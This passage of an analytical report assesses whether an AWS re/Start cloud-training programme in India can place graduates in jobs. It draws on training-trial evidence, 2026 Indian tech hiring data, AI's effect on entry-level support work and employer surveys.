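The economists also argue that companies provide less training in general technical skills than would be useful to all of them, because a trained worker may leave for a competitor. A charity or a government can fill the gap. By this reasoning, the Linux and networking lessons in re/Start are a better use of public money than instruction in one company's products.

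According to Arnold Ventures, Per Scholas staff looked for people who could complete the course but were not "so qualified that they could easily find a job" without it. The Indian re/Start partners that require a technical degree and a good test score apply only the first of these criteria. Choosing the commerce graduate in Salem over a computing graduate might lower Cultus's placement rate but increase the number of people for whom the course makes a difference.

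Links with employers would be the hardest part to copy. Per Scholas's staff had years to build theirs in one city, and the organisation gave places to about 350 people over two years of recruitment for WorkAdvance. Cultus has 10,000 places to fill across India. Maguire and colleagues warned that the organisations they studied were small and that expansion would be difficult, because such training depends on knowing what particular local employers need.

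### Trials in India and other lower-income countries

American results may not carry over to India, where far more people work informally and employers may value certificates differently. Trials of job training in poorer countries have usually found smaller gains. Frohnweiler and colleagues (2025), who ran a trial of vocational training in Ghana, call the evidence "mixed" and note that recent reviews suggest perhaps only very well-designed programmes raise employment or earnings.

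A 2017 review by the World Bank economist David McKenzie found that an offer of vocational training raised employment by about 2.3 percentage points on average in the trials he collected. An effect of that size among 10,000 learners would put about 230 more people in work.

In 2016, Sarojini Hirshleifer and colleagues reported on a large trial of the Turkish state's courses for unemployed people. The courses had almost no effect on whether people found work, although both officials and applicants had expected a large effect. Trainees got somewhat better jobs in the first year, more so when a private company had taught them, but that advantage disappeared within three years.

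The trial closest in subject to the Indian programme took place in Nigeria, where Kevin Croke, Markus Goldstein and Alaka Holla studied a course in digital services for university graduates in five cities. Two years later, people with a place on the course were 26% more likely to be working in the information and communications technology sector, but no more likely to have a job. The course had moved graduates from one kind of work to another, which benefits them if the new jobs pay better or offer better prospects. The Indian programme might similarly move a commerce graduate in Salem into a technology job from the office work they would otherwise have found.

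Results were more encouraging for a subsidised tailoring course in Delhi. Pushkar Maitra and Subha Mani followed women from poor households who had applied for the course. Six months after it ended, women who had been offered a place were six percentage points more likely to be employed than those who had not. Their monthly earnings were 150% higher, though from a very low starting point because few of the women had been earning. The gains were still there after 18 months. Many of these women could work for themselves with a sewing machine, whereas a junior cloud worker needs an employer.

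Proof of skill can by itself help job seekers in poorer countries. Athey and Palikot mention a study in Uganda in which certificates for "soft" skills, such as communication, raised employment prospects and earnings. They also describe their own earlier study of a programme that helped women build portfolios to show employers their technical skills. The programme had large effects on the search for technology jobs. Cultus could similarly give each re/Start graduate a record of her lab work at little cost.

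### When a trainee takes someone else's job

Even a well-run trial can overstate the benefit to a whole city. If a company in Salem has one vacancy and gives it to a re/Start graduate, another applicant does not get the job. The graduate would count as a success in the trial, but the total number of people in work would be the same.

Katz and colleagues discuss an experiment in France that varied how many young jobseekers in each area received help with their search. Where unemployment was high, much of the gain for those who got help came at the expense of those who did not. The researchers found no such loss where jobs were plentiful. Training people for expanding industries should reduce this displacement, and it disappears if employers have vacancies that nobody can fill. Whether the 10,000 learners add to total employment or only compete for existing jobs therefore depends on how many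 entry-level cloud jobs India has and where they are.

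## What hiring data and employer surveys say about beginners' jobs

The staffing firm Xpheno expected Indian technology employers to have 134,000 vacancies in December 2026, about 15,000 of them at entry level (Ghosh, 2026, *IT Services Hiring Demand Jumps 88% In India; Tech Jobs Increase 29%*). The total covers IT services companies, software firms, startups, the Indian offices of foreign companies and technology jobs in other industries.

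Far fewer of these jobs would suit someone with a first cloud certificate. Xpheno counts jobs for people with up to two years' experience as entry-level, according to CIOL (2026), an Indian technology news site, so some of the 15,000 jobs will go to people who have already worked in the industry. Only about half of all vacancies are for engineering and technology work, and the rest are in functions such as sales and consulting. If entry-level jobs divide the same way, about 7,600 are technical, including programming and testing as well as running cloud systems. Xpheno's published figures don't show how many are for cloud beginners.

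However, 15,000 is only the number of jobs open at one time. If employers took two months to fill each job, they would fill 90,000 in a year, nine times the number of places in the intensive tier.

Re/Start graduates would face plenty of competition for beginners' jobs. 虎嗅网's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭* (2026), a Chinese translation of British and Indian press articles, gives an unemployment rate of 11.2% for Indian graduates in 2025, against 3.1% for the whole workforce. Between 8 and 10 million people enter the labour market each year, and more than 45% of graduates in work have low-level jobs. The site's summary calls the 11.2% figure youth unemployment, but the article applies it to graduates. Neither rate includes people who have stopped looking for a job, so neither measures how many young people are outside both work and training.

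### From the June low to the December recovery

Xpheno's count changed a great deal during 2026.

| Month in 2026 | All technology openings | Mid-senior | Entry-level | Entry-level share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 119,000 | 63,000 | 15,000 | 13% |
| June | 93,000 | 46,000 | 10,000 | 11% |
| December | 134,000 | 72,000 | 15,000 | 11% |

The June total was the lowest for 28 months and 17% below that of June 2025. Entry-level openings had fallen further, by 44%, according to People Matters' *India's tech hiring drops to 28-month low* (2026). The market then recovered quickly, and Business Standard's *IT services hiring demand hits 18-month high in September* (2026) put the September total at 117,000. Xpheno's co-founder, Kamal Karanth, thought companies were opening jobs they had held back during a long hiring slowdown.

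Employers had 41,000 more openings in December 2026 than in June, but only 5,000 of the additional openings were at entry level. Compared with March, total openings had risen by 15,000 and entry-level openings had not changed. The 44% fall implies that there were about 18,000 entry-level openings in June 2025, so beginners had fewer to apply for in December 2026 than 18 months earlier, despite the recovery.

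Openings across the whole market are also well below their peak. According to Sharma (2026), employers had 260,000 openings in early 2022, almost twice the December figure.

### Why the reports seem to disagree

Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026) reported that demand for AI, cloud and cybersecurity staff held up when overall hiring reached its low in June. Total hiring can fall while demand for these specialists holds steady because they are a minority of hires. For example, if specialist roles make up 20 of every 100 openings and the other 80 fall by a quarter, total openings drop by 20% even though specialist openings are unchanged.

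In August the job site foundit reported that demand for technology work had grown 10% in a year, although one in four entry-level IT jobs had disappeared. IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reports a 10% rise in the index for IT occupations, which includes programmers who work for banks, and a 6% fall in the index for the IT industry, which excludes them.

The "one in four" figure seems to come from the IT industry's share of all hiring of "freshers", the Indian term for people starting their first job. That share fell from 32% to 24%. Because fresher hiring across all industries also fell by 10%, the number of freshers joining IT companies probably dropped by about a third.

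The five largest IT services companies added 16,055 staff between April and September, compared with 3,097 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The earlier figure was low mainly because the largest company, Tata Consultancy Services, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. The five companies employ more than a million people, so the increase was less than 2%.

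It also subtracts everyone who left, so it is a poor guide to how many beginners found jobs. Infosys recruited 8,000 freshers in those six months, but its total staff grew by only about 4,500.

Later in October, CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) reported that India's five biggest IT companies were hiring far fewer graduates. The research firm UnearthInsight estimated that new graduates still accounted for 60% to 65% of the companies' net growth. But its founder, Gaurav Vasu, expected the five to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people over the full year, which would be the smallest increase in a decade.

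TCS still expected to recruit 25,000 freshers in the year to March 2027, and Infosys 20,000. Their combined total of 45,000 is three times Xpheno's count of entry-level openings, partly because large companies recruit directly from colleges. Wipro, for example, had hired 1,000 freshers from engineering campuses by October. The commerce graduate in Salem would not meet those recruiters unless Cultus arranged it.

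#### Who does the counting

Nearly all these figures come from companies in the recruitment business. Xpheno, CIEL HR, TeamLease and Adecco supply staff, while Naukri, foundit and Indeed run job sites. They see vacancies before any government survey can record them, but they benefit when employers believe that skilled people are scarce.

CIEL HR's report of November 2026 found that contract staffing in IT grew 10.1% in the year to March 2026, against 2.3% for permanent employment, according to IANS's *Contract staffing in India's tech sector grows four times faster* (2026). CIEL HR's chief executive recommended flexible staffing, which his company sells. The finding may well be correct, since TCS also reported using more subcontractors, but the recruiter's figure is not reliable enough to use alone.

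Forecasts call for even more caution. After Adecco made its prediction in IANS's *Tech jobs in India to grow 12-15 pc in 2026*, openings in June were 17% lower than a year earlier, but by December they were 29% higher. The forecast could therefore look far too high or too low depending on the month. Xpheno expected the number of people working in IT to grow by only 4% to 5% in the year to March 2027. Vacancies can rise much faster than employment because about two-thirds of them are to replace people who have left.

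### Cloud engineers and cloud beginners

Most of the demand for cloud skills is for experienced people. CIEL HR found that nearly 80% of technology hiring demand was for experienced staff, mainly those who had worked for four to eight years. Sashi Kumar, who runs Indeed in India, told Business Standard in September that employers would pay a premium for people who could apply AI, cloud and digital skills quickly.

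An employer can therefore have trouble finding a cloud engineer and still reject every re/Start graduate who applies. It wants an engineer who can design a system, estimate its running costs and decide what to do when it fails. A graduate of a three-month course has practised some of these tasks under supervision. She could become that engineer in four or five years, but only if an employer hires her as a beginner.

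The evidence that cloud jobs in particular are growing is weaker than headlines suggest. Neeti Sharma, chief executive of TeamLease Digital, said in October that AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering roles were growing by about 16% a year while overall IT hiring had declined by 3%. Naukri published the same two figures for June, but *AI Jobs Rise 16% in India’s IT Sector as Overall Listings Fall* (Jungco, 2026) describes the 16% as growth in AI roles alone. If Sharma was using Naukri's data, the 16% does not measure growth in cloud jobs.

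### How much of the support work AI can do

The jobs that re/Start partners name for their graduates, such as first-line support and IT technician, are among those Sharma said were shrinking. She listed application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and "L1/L2" services. L1 staff log faults and apply standard fixes, and L2 staff investigate the faults L1 staff can't fix. She said AI was reducing the need for routine work in all these areas, and that companies were laying off more people than they hired as replacements.

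For example, an AI agent with access to the shop's AWS account could now do the whole repair of the broken website described earlier. The company would still want a person to decide how much access the agent gets, approve the change and explain the failure to the shop's owner. But someone who used to handle six faults a day might supervise the repair of 30, so the company would need fewer people for the same number of faults.

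Sharma said the losses were heaviest among people with five to 12 years' experience. This is bad for beginners too, because some of those people will apply for the remaining support jobs, and an employer could choose someone who has done the work for years over a beginner with a certificate.

IT之家's *印度IT行业领袖警告：AI或致应届毕业生更难进入科技行业* (2026) reports a similar warning from Rajesh Nambiar, who heads Nasscom, India's largest technology industry association. Nambiar said in November that graduates might find it harder to enter the industry as AI takes over basic programming and software testing. Nasscom's member companies do the hiring, so he is well placed to know their plans.

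The hiring data and employer surveys don't measure how many beginners' jobs AI has removed. Researchers could estimate that number by tracking the employment of young and older workers in the same occupations over time, and comparing occupations where AI can do much of the work with those where it can do little. The Indian vacancy counts sort jobs by years of experience, but not by how much of the work AI can do.

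### Weak demand and earlier over-hiring

Indian IT companies depend on foreign clients, especially in the United States. The Week (2026) reported that Xpheno blamed the June low largely on events there. In January, Rediff's *India Tech Hiring Near 6-Year Low* (2026) had already mentioned economic uncertainty and a shortage of visible large deals. Companies also recruited too many people after the pandemic, and The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) lists this and automation as causes of the entry-level cuts.

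The timing supports these explanations. Openings peaked in early 2022, before generative AI was in wide use, and the slowdown has lasted since 2023. The rebound in the second half of 2026 is also hard to explain if AI was the main cause of the June low, since AI did not become less capable between June and December.

In January, entry-level openings were down 18% from a year earlier and senior openings were down 22%. That looks more like a general shortage of work than AI mainly replacing beginners, which should make entry-level openings fall faster than the others. By June the pattern had reversed, and entry-level openings were down 44%, compared with 17% for all openings. AI could explain the June figures, but so could a shortage of money, since employers might cut trainees first because they take time to become useful.

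Both causes are probably at work, and the rating agency Crisil Ratings thinks so too. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha, 2026) quotes Crisil director Aditya Jhaver as saying that clients now want the same results with fewer people. He thought mass recruitment was unlikely to return even if the companies' revenue again grew by more than 10% a year. If he is right, many beginners' jobs won't return as clients' spending recovers, and Cultus's first graduates will have fewer openings than if clients were simply short of money.

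Employers in Israel report that AI has contributed to both layoffs and hiring. In the Israel Innovation Authority's *High Tech Employment Survey* (2026), half the technology companies that planned layoffs in June said AI had a substantial impact on those plans, up from 29% six months earlier. Over the same period, the share that had recruited people because of AI rose from 3% to 10%. These percentages may not apply to India, because Israeli companies mostly develop their own technology, while India's largest employers do work for clients. Managers may also blame AI for layoffs to avoid admitting to poor sales.

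### New kinds of beginner job

AI-led roles made up 4% of entry-level hiring in India in foundit's August report, compared with about 1% a year earlier. Employers mostly recruit these beginners to operate AI systems, check the output and improve the results, rather than to build AI models.

The share has increased fourfold, but the number of jobs is small. If Indian employers hired 100 freshers a year ago and 90 now, the number in AI-led roles rose from about one to between three and four, while the IT industry's intake fell from 32 to about 22. The new AI-led roles would replace only about a quarter of the lost IT jobs, and fewer if some of them are in IT companies and so already counted in the 22.

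Employers also have a reason to keep recruiting beginners even if AI can do much of their work, because beginners become experienced engineers. CNA's interviewees warned of a later shortage of experienced workers unless companies and universities do more to develop young people. Foundit's chief executive, Tarun Sinha, made much the same argument. The risk of losing trained staff to competitors, which Katz and colleagues describe, weakens this incentive.

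Re/Start graduates could do some of the new work, such as checking an AI tool's fixes. Cultus could improve their chances of getting it by having them practise with an AI agent in the labs, including on faults where the agent's first answer is wrong.

### Jobs outside the largest cities

About 99,000 of the 134,000 openings in December, or 74%, were in major metropolitan regions. Bengaluru alone had 37,000 and Hyderabad 17,000.

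The trend in smaller cities looked better in June. Demand in Tier 2 and Tier 3 locations had doubled in a year, according to The Week, while demand in the largest cities had fallen by 40%. In and around the "megacities" there were 62% of openings, which left about 35,000 elsewhere. The number elsewhere was about the same in December, so if Xpheno used the same list of cities both times, nearly all the growth in those six months was in the biggest cities.

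Naukri's reports suggest that much of the growth in smaller cities is in other kinds of work. In September 2025, Naukri found that business process outsourcing, which includes call centres and back-office work for other companies, was driving recruitment in what it called emerging cities. People Matters reports that hiring in that industry rose 82% in Ahmedabad, 50% in Jaipur and 19% in Baroda. Ahmedabad has more than five million people, so it is not very typical of the places the skill ministry has in mind.

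Naukri (2026) reports that hiring trends differ widely among the smaller cities. In April 2026, white-collar hiring across all industries was up 15% from a year earlier in Surat and 12% in Jaipur, but down 8% in Bhubaneswar and 12% in Chandigarh. A national programme that used the same approach to finding jobs for trainees everywhere would suit some of these cities much better than others.

Employers outside the IT industry may also offer cloud work in smaller cities. Foundit found that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies were creating many technology roles. It later put the growth in IT roles across all industries at 20% for 2026, as reported in IANS's *India likely to see 1.38 crore white-collar jobs in 2027* (2026). A factory or hospital group that rents computers from AWS needs somebody to look after them. But it may need only one or two people, and a company with a single cloud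 worker is likely to want someone experienced.

The same report forecasts that white-collar hiring in Coimbatore, an industrial city about 160 kilometres from Salem, will grow by 12.5% in 2027, the highest rate of any city. That growth would follow a fall of almost 2% in 2026.

Foreign companies' offices in India, known as global capability centres, have been among the stronger employers. They had 20,000 technology openings in December, a third more than a year earlier. Xpheno's published figures do not break these openings down by city, so they do not show whether the centres are spreading to places like Salem. Even if some are, the centres account for only 15% of all technology openings.

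#### Working from home

Most companies want people in the office, which limits how far remote work can make up for a shortage of local employers. In December 82% of openings required full-time attendance, up from 70% in June. Remote openings had grown by 53% over the year, but only about 24,000 openings did not require full-time office work. Some of those were hybrid jobs, for which a learner in Salem would still have to live near the employer.

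If beginners had their usual 11% of the 24,000 openings, they would have about 2,700 nationwide. The true number is probably lower because employers tend to want new staff near someone who can help them. In February, Deccan Herald (2026) also reported that remote openings were rising while IT companies insisted on full-time office work. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that the remote share of technology jobs worldwide was at a record low in November.

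The learner in Salem would have the most vacancies to choose from if she moved to Bengaluru, which is closer than Chennai. That might be a good decision, but the programme's stated aim is to let people like her find work without relocating. If she stays, she is more likely to find a job outside technology. Fresher hiring across all industries was 16% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to Naukri figures reported in IANS's *India’s white-collar job market ends this fiscal strong* (2026). Hospitality and outsourcing led the growth, which extended to smaller cities. But Business Today's *India Inc cuts entry level hiring, bets big on high skilled professionals* (2026), published in June, reported that white-collar hiring growth had slowed to 1% and entry-level recruitment was under pressure, so a job outside technology is not a secure option either.

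### What employers say trainees lack

The staffing company Gi Group Holding surveyed 750 employers and 579 candidates and early-career workers in 12 industries and eight large Indian cities. Business Standard's *Govt skilling programmes struggle to produce workplace-ready talent* (2026) reported the results in September.

When hiring, 47% of the employers gave government certificates no weight, and only 11% prioritised or automatically shortlisted candidates who had one. Far more, 76%, shortlisted candidates based on practical readiness, which they judged by things like fluency with software, certificates and internships. Only 6% relied on academic results.

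Many applicants fail before the interview. More than 60% of employers said fewer than 40% of entry-level candidates passed the first tests of skill and subject knowledge. Among trainees who did not get a permanent job, 38% named "behavioural agility" as the main gap, 34% named outdated equipment or software, and 13% named a mismatch over pay. Sonal Arora, who runs Gi Group in India, complained that practical experience on some schemes was only a "check in the box".

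The survey has several weaknesses as a guide to the cloud programme. Its findings on government training concern workplace apprenticeships under the National Apprenticeship Promotion Scheme, not online courses. A quarter of participants got a full-time job with the organisation that trained them, and a third used their certificates to look for work elsewhere. The quarter figure leaves out anyone who found a job with another employer, so it is not comparable with PMKVY's placement rates. Business Standard does not report how Gi Group chose its respondents, and the survey did not include employers in smaller cities.

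Gi Group also has a financial interest in the survey's results. It sells recruitment and training services, and employers who distrust government schemes may be more willing to pay for them. But it earns money from running apprenticeships under the scheme it criticises, so publishing poor results could have hurt that business.

The AWS name may help re/Start graduates. Among respondents, 45% valued private and online-learning certificates most, compared with 24% for university certificates and 15% for government ones. Business Standard attributes these preferences to "employees", which could be a mistake for "employers". A graduate might therefore do better to put the AWS Certification at the top of her CV than to emphasise NSDC's part in the programme.

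Outdated equipment should not be a problem on a course that uses working AWS services. Behaviour at work is harder to teach online, because learners studying alone at home get little practice dealing with an impatient customer or asking a busy colleague for help. Cultus could have learners handle simulated support calls in pairs and write up each fault for the next shift.
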